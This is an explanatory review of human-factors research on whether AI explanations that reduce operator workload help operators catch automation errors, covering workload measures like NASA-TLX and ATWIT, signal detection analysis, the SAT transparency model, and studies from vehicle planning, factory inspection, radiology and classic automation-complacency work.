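# Do AI explanations that reduce operators' workload help them catch AI errors?

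## Operators, explanations, workload and missed errors

In defence, aviation, healthcare and many other fields, an AI or other automated system now recommends decisions, and a person called the operator supervises it and can accept, reject or correct what it does. This arrangement is called supervised automation. Designers often add an explanation, meaning information about why the system made a recommendation. They hope this will make the operator's work easier and help the operator notice more of the system's mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have long disputed whether these two benefits occur together.

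In a task from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), an operator must send one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. The vehicles differ in how quickly they would arrive, how easily third parties would discover them and how much fuel they would burn. The importance of each factor varies by mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, raise or lower the values. A decision aid, the Recommender, combines this information and recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The operator has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B. The Recommender is right on three missions out of four.

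The sparser screen shows how heavily the Recommender weighted each capability and little else about its reasoning. The fuller screen also marks which vehicle did better on each capability and adds bar graphs of the calculated scores, with a symbol above each bar for every condition included in the calculation. If the Recommender left rain out of its calculation, the rain symbol appears on the map but not above the bar. An operator can catch the error by comparing the map with the graph, but one who moves on after seeing the green border around Plan A's bar will miss it and may still find the fuller screen easier to use.

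Someone who claims that the fuller screen "helps" could therefore mean that operators spend less effort on each mission, make the right choice more often overall, or stop more of the wrong recommendations. People often confuse these results, but none of them guarantees the others. Because most recommendations are right, an operator can become more accurate just by rejecting fewer good ones, which is what Tatasciore and colleagues found when they ran the task.

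### Transparency and the ways supervision fails

Explanations are one form of transparency, the human-factors term for how much a system's display shows of its aims, reasoning and expected results. A common scheme, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, has three levels: the system's goals, the rationale for its advice, and the results it projects if the operator follows it. The sparser vehicle screen corresponds roughly to the level of goals, and the fuller one to all three levels. A confidence rating ("highly confident", "somewhat confident") is a borderline case because it indicates how likely the advice is to be right but gives no reason. Tatasciore and colleagues treat it as separate from transparency.

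Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. The opposite error, rejecting output that is right, is known in the human-factors literature as disuse. A researcher who knows the right answers can count both outcomes, but the counts do not show why an operator went wrong. Several other terms describe possible reasons.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A low rate of checking is therefore not always complacent. An operator who checks one output in fifty may be checking enough if the system almost never fails and a failure would do little harm. A complacent operator can also go a long time without causing visible harm if the system happens to be right.

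Automation bias is using automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. In the vehicle task, it would mean choosing Plan A because the Recommender suggested it, without working through the capabilities and the weather. Distinguishing automation bias from overreliance is useful, although writers sometimes use the terms as synonyms. An operator who searches diligently but misreads the graph and accepts a wrong recommendation shows overreliance without automation bias.

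Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events that need a response. It can fail even when an operator fully intends to check, for instance late in a long shift in which nothing has gone wrong. There are competing theories about why monitoring fails and how far these failures share a cause.

Verification cost, the time and effort needed to check whether a particular output is right, differs from the total demand of the job. A display that lays out the information neatly could make the whole task feel easier, yet leave it just as hard to find out that the Recommender failed to account for the rain.

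### How researchers measure workload

Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator, and researchers usually measure it by asking operators about it. The most influential questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, from the 1980s. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defined workload broadly, as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. By this definition, workload depends on the task, the circumstances and the person's skill, behaviour and perceptions, so the same screen can impose different workloads on two operators.

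The questionnaire has six scales. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) groups them into three that concern what the task imposes and three that concern how the person interacts with it. The first three are mental demand (thinking, deciding, remembering and searching), physical demand (pushing, pulling and similar activity) and temporal demand (the time pressure the person felt). The other three are effort (how hard the person had to work to reach their level of performance), frustration (from secure and relaxed to irritated and stressed) and performance (how successful the person thinks they were).

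In the original procedure the person also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is the weighted average:

overall workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

According to *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), researchers commonly skip the NASA-TLX weights because weighting takes time and its added benefit is unclear. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the full version yields more insight and places a reasonable burden on participants. The choice can matter when comparing studies of explanations, because two that report "lower NASA-TLX" may have computed the score differently.

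The questionnaire can give a lower workload score when operators miss errors, for two reasons. First, its performance scale runs from good to poor, and a good rating lowers the workload score. An operator who has unknowingly accepted several wrong recommendations may sincerely report good performance, which lowers the score a little. Second, Hart and Staveland observed that people under heavy demand can reduce the workload they experience by shedding tasks, lowering their standards or refusing to try harder. A supervisor of automation can easily skip checking, since the recommendation is already there to accept. One would therefore expect a lower score both when a display makes checking easier and when an operator has stopped doing much of it.

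The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) uses a single rating instead. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, Stein (1985) had controllers press one of ten buttons every minute during a simulation, from 1 for low workload to 10 for high. Stein assumed that people experience workload as a whole and can report it accurately. The ratings followed the difficulty of the traffic and agreed fairly well with those of two observers who were also controllers (a correlation of 0.86). Fincannon and Ahlstrom (2014), in *Scale Size of the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT)*, list the original button labels, which made each rating partly a forecast of the controller's own mistakes. Buttons 1 and 2 meant that all tasks were complete, 3 to 5 that there was little chance of error, 6 to 8 that there was some chance of error, and 9 and 10 that tasks were likely to be missed.

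Tatasciore and colleagues used the ten points with plainer labels, from very low to very high, and asked for a rating after every mission. Researchers can therefore compare workload on missions where the system was right with workload on missions where it was wrong, which are the ones that bear on error-catching. A single NASA-TLX score, collected at the end of a session of a hundred missions, combines the two and mostly reflects the missions on which the system was right.

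Physiological measures of workload, such as heart rate and its variability, pupil size, eye movements and blinks, do not rely on self-report. But Kuo and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which signals are most reliable, and the signals do not agree well with each other. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014) reports a separate factor for each bodily system and no general factor behind the several measures studied. Heart-rate variability is usually thought to fall as workload rises, but *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes studies in which greater task demands raised it and others in which they lowered it. In *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017), blinks correlated with NASA-TLX ratings on a combined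 monitoring and resource-management task but not on a less visual communications task.

Part of this disagreement is probably measurement noise. Matthews and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain all of it and that the various measures may not share a single underlying thing called workload. If so, a lower rating with unchanged pupils is not necessarily a mistake, because the two may reflect different things.

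Workload can also rise without performance getting worse. Almost everyone does well on a very easy task and badly on a very hard one, so workload can vary a good deal while performance stays the same. People can also work harder to protect their results, so a low error rate may hide a great deal of effort. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, found that conditions which led people to invest more effort both improved their performance and raised their workload ratings. An operator who checks properly might therefore catch more errors and report a higher workload.

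Workload ratings also depend on how well people believe they are doing. In *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, people rated their workload higher the further the feedback showed them to be from their goal, but their reaction times and ability to discriminate did not change with the feedback in the same way.

The correlations that Matthews and colleagues collected illustrate how loosely workload is linked to performance. Among 342 people on a 12-minute vigilance task, overall NASA-TLX workload had almost no correlation with how well they told targets from other events (−0.01). Those who reported more effort did somewhat better (0.23), and those who thought they had done badly tended to have done worse (−0.42). The overall score combines these scales, so their opposite relations to performance can cancel out. Researchers studying explanations therefore have to count caught errors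 directly, because they can't infer the number from a workload score.

### Counting caught and missed errors

When an operator can only accept or reject an AI's output, there are four possible results. The operator can accept a right output (a hit), reject a right output, reject a wrong output (a correct rejection) or accept a wrong output (a false acceptance). The hit rate is the share of right outputs that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and it is the most direct measure of how well the operator catches errors. The false acceptance rate is one minus the correct rejection rate.

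The response of interest here is accepting a recommendation, so a hit is a good recommendation that the operator accepted, and catching an error counts as a correct rejection. In medical screening, by contrast, a hit is usually a detected disease.

Neither rate is enough on its own to judge an operator. An operator who rejects every output has a perfect correct rejection rate but also rejects every right output. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of thing from their tendency to favor one answer. Applied here, it assumes that each output gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that the operator accepts any output that looks sounder than some cutoff. In its simplest form, the theory treats the impressions from right and wrong outputs as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with right outputs looking sounder on average.

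Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. Response bias, written c, locates the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves:

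c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)].

A value of zero means the operator leans neither way, and a negative value means the operator leans towards accepting. Since z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers slightly adjust rates of exactly 0 or 1 before applying the formulas. For example, if an operator rejects all 25 wrong outputs, a standard correction sets the false acceptance rate to 0.5/25, or 0.02.

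Overall accuracy doesn't show whether operators catch more errors, as an invented example illustrates. Of 100 outputs, 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without an explanation, the operator accepts 80% of the right outputs and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, the operator accepts 88% of the right outputs but still rejects 60% of the wrong ones. The last column of the table adds a different explanation that gives the same overall accuracy, 81%, with different acceptance and rejection rates.

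| | No explanation | Explanation that raises hits | Explanation that raises correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 75) | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Right outputs rejected | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 25) | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.43 | 1.84 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.46 | 0.08 |

The explanation that raises hits does not help the operator catch wrong outputs, although it improves the usual measures. Accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, and sensitivity from about 1.10 to about 1.43. The operator accepts 10 wrong outputs per 100 decisions with or without the explanation, and all six additional correct decisions are about recommendations that were correct. With the other explanation, accuracy is also 81%, but the operator accepts only 4 wrong outputs.

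Accuracy cannot distinguish the two because it weights the rates by how common right and wrong outputs are, so it depends less on catching errors when errors are rarer. Here the hit rate counts for three quarters of accuracy and the correct rejection rate for one quarter. An operator who accepted all 100 outputs unread would score 75%, the same as the operator who had no explanation and caught 15 errors.

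The benefit also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the first explanation cuts the number of mistakes by almost a quarter but total harm by only about 5%, from 115 units to 109. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, total harm would also fall by almost a quarter. Rejecting good advice wastes time and can do damage, so a higher hit rate is worth something, but it does not make the operator a better safeguard against wrong outputs.

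The fall in c from about −0.29 to −0.46 indicates a stronger leaning towards acceptance, but it doesn't show that the explanation made the operator credulous. The operator accepted no more wrong outputs than before, and c falls whenever the hit rate rises while the false acceptance rate stays the same. The operator became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the only effect was that they accepted more of the right ones. If sensitivity had risen to 1.43 while c stayed at −0.29, the correct rejection rate would have been about 66%, and between 8 and 9 wrong outputs would have passed instead of 10.

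Now suppose that the operator also reports a lower workload with the explanation. The unchanged 60% could have more than one cause. The operator may have checked as often as before, and the explanation didn't help with the errors that remained. Or the operator may have checked less often but more effectively, so that the two changes cancelled out. The first case would call for a more informative explanation, and the second for some way of keeping the operator checking. When an explanation makes supervision easier, do people use the effort it saves to look for the system's mistakes, or do they look less?

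## The view that explanations free attention for checking

Researchers who study transparency mostly expect operators to put the effort that explanations save into better supervision. This view developed in defence and industry, where one person may oversee several vehicles or a whole plant. It has also had official support. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the US Defense Science Board in 2016 listed low observability and low predictability among the barriers to human trust in autonomous systems.

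### The argument from limited attention

The argument starts from operators' limited attention. Someone supervising several uninhabited vehicles has to follow their positions, replan when the mission changes and answer messages. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, warns that under these demands operators may lose track of the situation, rely on the system too much or lose their own skills. On this view, overload is one cause of complacency, so relieving it should make operators check more.

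An operator who receives a recommendation without reasons has to work out the reasons before judging it. If a system recommends that a convoy take a different road, the operator must guess whether fog, a threat or a fuel shortage prompted the advice, and look for signs of each, before considering whether the reason is a good one. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* gives a similar example, in which a robot that reports the cause of abnormal road conditions spares people unnecessary guesses and mental computation.

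A good display removes this work. If the recommendation comes with the words "dense fog", the operator can go straight to the weather report. The attention that would have gone into guessing can go into judging the advice, so the operator should catch more bad recommendations without working harder.

An explanation also gives the operator something specific to check. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency* describes a system that plans around three constraints. The operator knows that one of them is unimportant, perhaps from an intelligence report that the system has not received. If the display lists the constraints, the operator can tell the system to ignore that one. Without the list, the operator may never realise that the plan could be better.

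An explanation can expose an error by supplying information the operator lacked, even if the operator works as hard as before. If explanations help by freeing attention, however, some part of the job should become easier.

Supporters of transparency accept that long descriptions and complicated animations take effort to process, and that a display helps only if it saves more effort than it takes to read. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency* cites a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but also slowed their decisions and raised their workload.

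Supporters want operators to have calibrated trust in the system, not simply more trust. Operators with calibrated trust rely on the system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. Supporters therefore favour displays that show when the system is uncertain. Operators then have a reason to look harder at those cases and can more safely rely on the system in the others.

### The three levels of the transparency model

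This group relies mainly on the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to decide what a display should show. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014, drawing on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. The theory distinguishes perceiving what is relevant in one's surroundings, understanding what it means as a whole, and projecting what will happen next. A fighter pilot, for example, perceives three enemy aircraft, works out from their positions what they may be trying to do, and judges how likely they are to attack. The SAT model's levels of goals, rationale and projected results follow the same scheme.

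The display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad, shows what this means in practice.

At level 1, the display shows the robot's location, its current goal, its remaining resources, and what it has detected about its surroundings and the soldiers near it. A soldier can see that the robot is heading for a rally point by a certain route, but not why it chose that route.

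At level 2, an icon also shows the main motive behind the robot's current action, such as saving time or conserving resources. If the robot takes a detour to save fuel when the squad is in a hurry, the soldier can now see the conflict.

Level 3 adds the predicted outcome. Red blocks beside an icon show the robot's prediction of how heavily the action will draw on its resources, from one block for low use to three for severe use. Another version of the display also shows uncertainty at this level. One solid block followed by a half-transparent one means the robot predicts low use, but moderate use is possible.

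The levels need not all appear at once. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning.

In an experiment with this display, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used all four versions. The experimenters tested situation awareness with questions about the robot's status, its reasons and its future state. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better with all three levels than with only the first two. With all three, they also predicted its future state better than with either sparser display. Adding uncertainty did not improve their answers further. Workload did not differ between the versions.

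This is encouraging for supporters because the fuller displays gave participants more information without measurably increasing their workload. But participants did not have to accept or reject the robot's decisions, so the experiment could not show whether they would have caught its mistakes. Someone can correctly predict that a robot will take a detour without realising that the detour is a bad idea.

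### Evidence from operators who could reject advice

Mercado and colleagues (2016) gave participants that choice. Their experiment, which Bhaskara describes in detail, is still among the best evidence for this view. The task resembled Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task, with a recommended Plan A and an alternative Plan B. Participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against the commander's intent. They had also received intelligence messages, only some of which were relevant.

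The sparsest display showed only the basic plan. The next added the system's reasoning, in a text box and in a wheel-like graphic whose wedges varied in size and colour with each factor. The fullest also showed the system's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

When participants saw the reasoning, they accepted 87% of the correct recommendations, 11 points more than with the basic plan. Adding uncertainty raised this only to 89%. The share of wrong recommendations they rejected rose much more, from about 55% with the basic plan (inferred from the 12-point gain with reasoning) to 67% with the reasoning and 81% with uncertainty added.

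They also accepted more of the good advice, so the improvement did not come from becoming more suspicious of everything. These average rates give a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.8 with the basic plan, 1.6 with the reasoning, and 2.1 with both the reasoning and the uncertainty. Decision times and NASA-TLX workload were about the same with all three displays.

Workload may have stayed the same because participants saved effort on reconstructing the system's reasons and spent it on judging them, as we would expect if explanations free attention for checking. Alternatively, the displays may have saved no effort and simply shown participants facts that they would otherwise have missed. The uncertainty marks produced the largest gain in correct rejections. That result fits the second reading at least as well as the first, because the marks pointed to the places where the recommendation might fail.

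The explanations also gave only accurate information, even when the system's recommendations were wrong, so participants never had to deal with a plausible but false reason. Real explanations often lack this advantage.

Wright and colleagues found in 2016 that more information can undo most of the benefit. Their participants guided a convoy with a route-planning system while also answering messages and watching for threats. When the system gave a reason for a change of route, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when it gave none. When the message also stated how old the fog report was, most of that improvement disappeared. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may have made participants less engaged in the task and more complacent. Overall workload did not differ between conditions in this study either.

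In the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, showing the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding projections or uncertainty did not reliably improve it. Three of the studies measured workload, and none found that transparency changed it.

A larger review came to a similar conclusion. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched systematically for controlled experiments and found 17, in which people responded to a system's proposals, supervised a system that acted, or only monitored one. The review found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to proposals or supervised, but it did not extend this conclusion to monitoring alone. The results also varied with the task, the kind of system and how well designers had built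 the extra information into the main display.

The finding "without added workload" is too weak to support the attention argument. It means that people could absorb the explanations without the job getting harder, but not necessarily that any part of the job got easier. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, later work on ship navigators, again found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) examined the question in a nuclear power plant simulator.

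Reviews of this kind mostly describe the direction of each result, while meta-analyses combine the effect sizes statistically. The evidence from meta-analyses is divided. Researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) as support for the view that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

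Transparency may still have an effect despite Rajabiyazdi's result. Ten studies may be too few to detect a modest benefit, and an average can hide differences between displays that help a good deal and displays that do nothing or get in the way. Wright and colleagues saw both kinds in one experiment. Task performance is also a broader measure than errors caught. But the result does rule out the assumption that a display will help merely because it is more transparent.

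### Factory workers and radiologists

Most of these experiments used simulated missions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on people doing their own jobs. Their factory result is among the most favourable in the literature.

The final sample was 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, who had almost 14 years' experience on average. Each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective, and approved or rejected each board. An AI gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100. The experimenters told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. Twenty-two workers saw only the score. The other 26 also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay highlighting the parts of the board that differed most from faultless boards. All 48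 workers could compare the board with a picture of a faultless one, and they had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved every board would therefore score 50%, even though 86% of the boards were good.

In the radiology study, which had the same design, 113 radiologists in the United States judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays contained lesions. The table gives the results of both studies. In it, accepting an AI output means agreeing with its verdict, whether "faultless" or "defective".

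| | Factory: score only | Factory: score and heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |
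| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.41 | 3.54 | 3.80 | 3.73 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.36 |

In the factory, workers with the heatmap found more defects, accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts and rejected more of its wrong ones than workers without it, and they took no longer. Nearly three quarters of those with the heatmap outperformed the AI working alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

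The workload figures come from a questionnaire in the supplement to the preprint of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which used NASA-TLX items. Workers with and without the heatmap gave almost the same ratings for mental demand and identical average ratings for effort, so the heatmap did not make the job feel easier. It may still have saved work. The experimenters excluded five of the 28 workers who started with the score alone because they ran out of time, against one of the 28 with the heatmap. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some workers were struggling without the explanation, and the ratings include only those who finished.

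For a safety inspector, the most worrying AI error is a defective board passed as faultless. According to the preprint, the AI made only five errors on the 200 boards. It missed two defects and raised three false alarms. Senoner and colleagues do not report the workers' responses to the two kinds of error separately, but the totals imply a minimum detection rate for missed defects. The 26 workers with the heatmap judged wrong outputs 130 times and rejected 96.9% of them, so they accepted only four. Even if all four were missed defects, the workers found the defect in 48 of the 52 cases where the AI had missed it, or 92%.

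The comparison with workers who saw only the score is less clear. They accepted 15 wrong outputs out of 110. Depending on how many of those 15 were missed defects rather than false alarms, they caught anywhere from about 66% to all of the defects that the AI had missed. The heatmap may therefore have helped workers catch many more of these defects, or the whole improvement may have come from dismissing false alarms.

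Most of the rise in defect detection came from boards that the AI had correctly flagged. A typical worker with only the score let about five defective boards through, compared with about two for a typical worker with the heatmap. Because the AI missed just two defects and workers accepted so few of its wrong outputs, at least three quarters of this improvement must have come from correctly flagged boards. Workers without the heatmap often saw a low score, could not find the fault and approved the board anyway. The heatmap showed them where to look. This benefits a factory, but the improvement comes from workers following good advice more often, not from catching the AI's errors.

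Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task online with people who had no experience of it. These participants rejected 79.1% of the AI's wrong outputs with the heatmap and 65.8% without it. The benefit therefore does not seem to require long experience, at least when people can compare each board with a faultless example. Participants' ratings of mental demand were again close, at 4.87 with the heatmap and 4.72 without.

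With the heatmap, the radiologists rejected slightly fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts, although Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. The radiologists' balanced accuracy still rose by 4.7 points because they accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts, while the share of lesions they found stayed at 90.4%. In their discussion, Senoner and colleagues attribute the better performance in general to people both following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong, but people got better at overruling it only in the task with the boards.

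The harm in the radiology study was probably limited. The AI again missed two cases and raised three false alarms. Radiologists in both groups found most of the lesions, so at least two thirds of the wrong outputs they accepted must have been false alarms. A false alarm might lead to an unnecessary scan but not to an overlooked cancer. The results may differ from those in the factory because faultless boards of one type all look alike, while healthy chests vary. A bright patch on an X-ray therefore still requires a difficult judgement, whereas one on a board is easy to compare with the reference picture.

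Both studies also showed defects or lesions more often than these workers and radiologists would normally see them, in 14% of the images, and the sessions lasted no more than 35 minutes. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well inspectors check after a whole day without seeing a defect.

### Where the released attention goes

Mercado's participants and the Siemens workers caught more errors with explanations than without them, which supports the view, but neither experiment shows that freed attention was the cause. Workload ratings stayed level in both, and the experimenters did not measure how much effort people moved from working out the system's reasons to checking its advice.

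The argument assumes that operators use the attention they save for checking. But they could use it to answer messages, watch for threats or get through the next case sooner, and might be right to do so if the system seldom fails. Bhaskara points out that researchers had not directly tested why transparency improved performance, and recommends measuring operators' situation awareness and how accurately they understand the system. Those measures would not show whether operators had looked at the evidence behind a recommendation, so researchers have to record checking itself. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues did this in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2021), measuring both operators' workload and how often they verified the automation's advice.

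Supporters of transparency have reason to doubt that operators automatically use freed attention for checking. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency* reports that RoboLeader, a planning system that coordinates a team of robots for one operator, lowered perceived workload and improved performance in early studies. But operators became complacent when RoboLeader had a high level of autonomy. Although their workload fell because they handed over work, not because they received an explanation, they still used too little of their spare attention for checking.

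## The view that easier work leads to less checking

The RoboLeader operators' complacency fits a view held by many researchers who study automation failures, that people watch a system closely mainly because the job forces them to. These researchers expect people to watch less, and notice fewer of the system's mistakes, when the job gets easier.

Easier work could lead to less checking in several ways. Operators may turn to other tasks once a system seems reliable. Easy work may reduce the attention they have available. An explanation may also make the system look competent, so that people accept more of its advice, right or wrong. Most of the evidence about attention comes from studies of automation that gave no explanations. The experiments with explanations mainly concern the impression of competence.

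### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of this view is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It describes industrial plants and flight decks where automatic controls did the routine work and a person stood by in case of trouble. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including making sure that the automation works.

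Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Citing studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a source of information effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

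Two of Bainbridge's remarks about displays also apply to explanations. First, a display ideal for normal conditions may hide the early signs of abnormal ones. Second, an operator may learn little about a plant from a display that takes no thought to read, because research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning. The second remark is a reason to doubt that the easiest display is always the best. However, Bainbridge offered it as speculation, and it concerns the knowledge an operator will need in a later emergency more than the chance of spotting an error now.

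Bainbridge also quoted a 1972 report by Sinaiko on people who worked with a computer to assign tasks. They seemed willing to let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If people used spare attention for supervision, we would expect them to override the computer more often when loads were light.

Other evidence in the same paper is more favourable to reducing operators' workload. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Bainbridge also thought that a person can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods, and works at a speed, that the person can follow. Otherwise, an operator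 who disagrees with the computer cannot trace where the disagreement began. Supporters of explanations could accept this argument for transparency as it stands.

### When attention moves to other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the effect that Bainbridge had described. Students worked on a simplified flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some, and the students had to notice and correct those themselves.

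For some students, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Students with the variable system detected about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for students with a constant system. The difference emerged after roughly 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, students had only the gauges to watch. They detected the system's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or variable.

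These students had less work than those in the first experiment, and they monitored better. So a light workload does not by itself make people stop checking. The first group seems to have monitored worse because other tasks visibly needed them while the system's behaviour gave them no reason to look back at it. On this evidence, supporters of transparency are right that overload can cause complacency. But the result also suggests that operators with several jobs may give any attention they save to the other jobs.

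Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) developed this into a general account, in which complacency and automation bias both result from how people distribute their attention. An operator with several tasks gives a little less attention to the automated one. Because the system usually works, nothing bad happens, so the operator concludes that it was safe to look away and looks even less the next time. Some operators look at the right gauge but don't take in what it shows. In the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, the effect appeared in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

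Explanations might have the same effect. An operator with messages to answer might glance at the screen, see that the system has given a reason, and go back to the messages. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) ran an online study of a decision aid and were surprised by how little time many participants spent on its explanations. These participants could hardly have used the explanations to find errors. But people may also skip an explanation because they find it useless, so short reading times are only weak evidence that they trusted the system too much.

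### When easy work shrinks attention

The argument that explanations free attention depends on the assumption that a person has a fixed amount of it, so that attention no longer needed for one task is available for another. Young and Stanton (2002) questioned this assumption with their theory of malleable attentional resources, in which the total amount of attention shrinks when a task demands little.

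As a made-up example, suppose an operator has 100 units of attention and the job uses 80, leaving 20 for extra checks. A better display cuts the job's demand to 50. If the operator's total attention stays at 100, 50 units are left for checks. If it shrinks to 60, only 10 are left, fewer than before the display improved.

Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator. The car controlled its speed, its steering, both or neither. Whenever they had time, drivers compared pairs of rotated figures on a side screen, and eye recordings measured how long they looked at it. As the car did more of the driving, drivers gave fewer correct answers for each second they spent looking at the screen. Young and Stanton concluded that the drivers' attentional capacity had fallen along with the workload.

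The drivers may instead have taken their time over the figures because they had little else to do, which would produce the same numbers as a smaller capacity. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the students monitored well when they had only gauges to watch. However, those students had malfunctions to find fairly often, and people may cope worse when failures are rare.

The theory also fits explanations poorly because it applies when demand falls very low, as it does for someone sitting in a self-driving car. A person who has to accept or reject a recommendation every 25 seconds is still fairly busy, and most transparency experiments found no drop in workload. Shrinking attention is a more plausible danger during long, quiet shifts than when a recommendation comes with a reason.

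### From automation to explanations

The best overall evidence for the trade-off between ease and safety is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system that only gathers information has a low degree of automation, one that also interprets the information has a higher degree, and one that chooses or carries out the action has a higher degree still.

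Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings matched. Tau runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

| As the degree of automation rises | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
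| Self-rated workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, somewhat lower workload and worse performance after the automation broke down. The workload result is the least consistent. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no change in four.

The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared systems that only interpret information with systems that also select an action. In those experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, though not all six tested a breakdown. People who still choose the action themselves apparently stay familiar enough with the situation to take over.

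The meta-analysis is less relevant to catching errors than it first appears. Its breakdown measure shows how well people did a task by hand after the automation had stopped completely. The failure was obvious, so they did not have to notice that the automation was wrong. An operator who is out of practice at flying the aircraft might still be quick to reject bad advice. The analysis counted accepting incorrect advice only as one of many signs of poor situation awareness.

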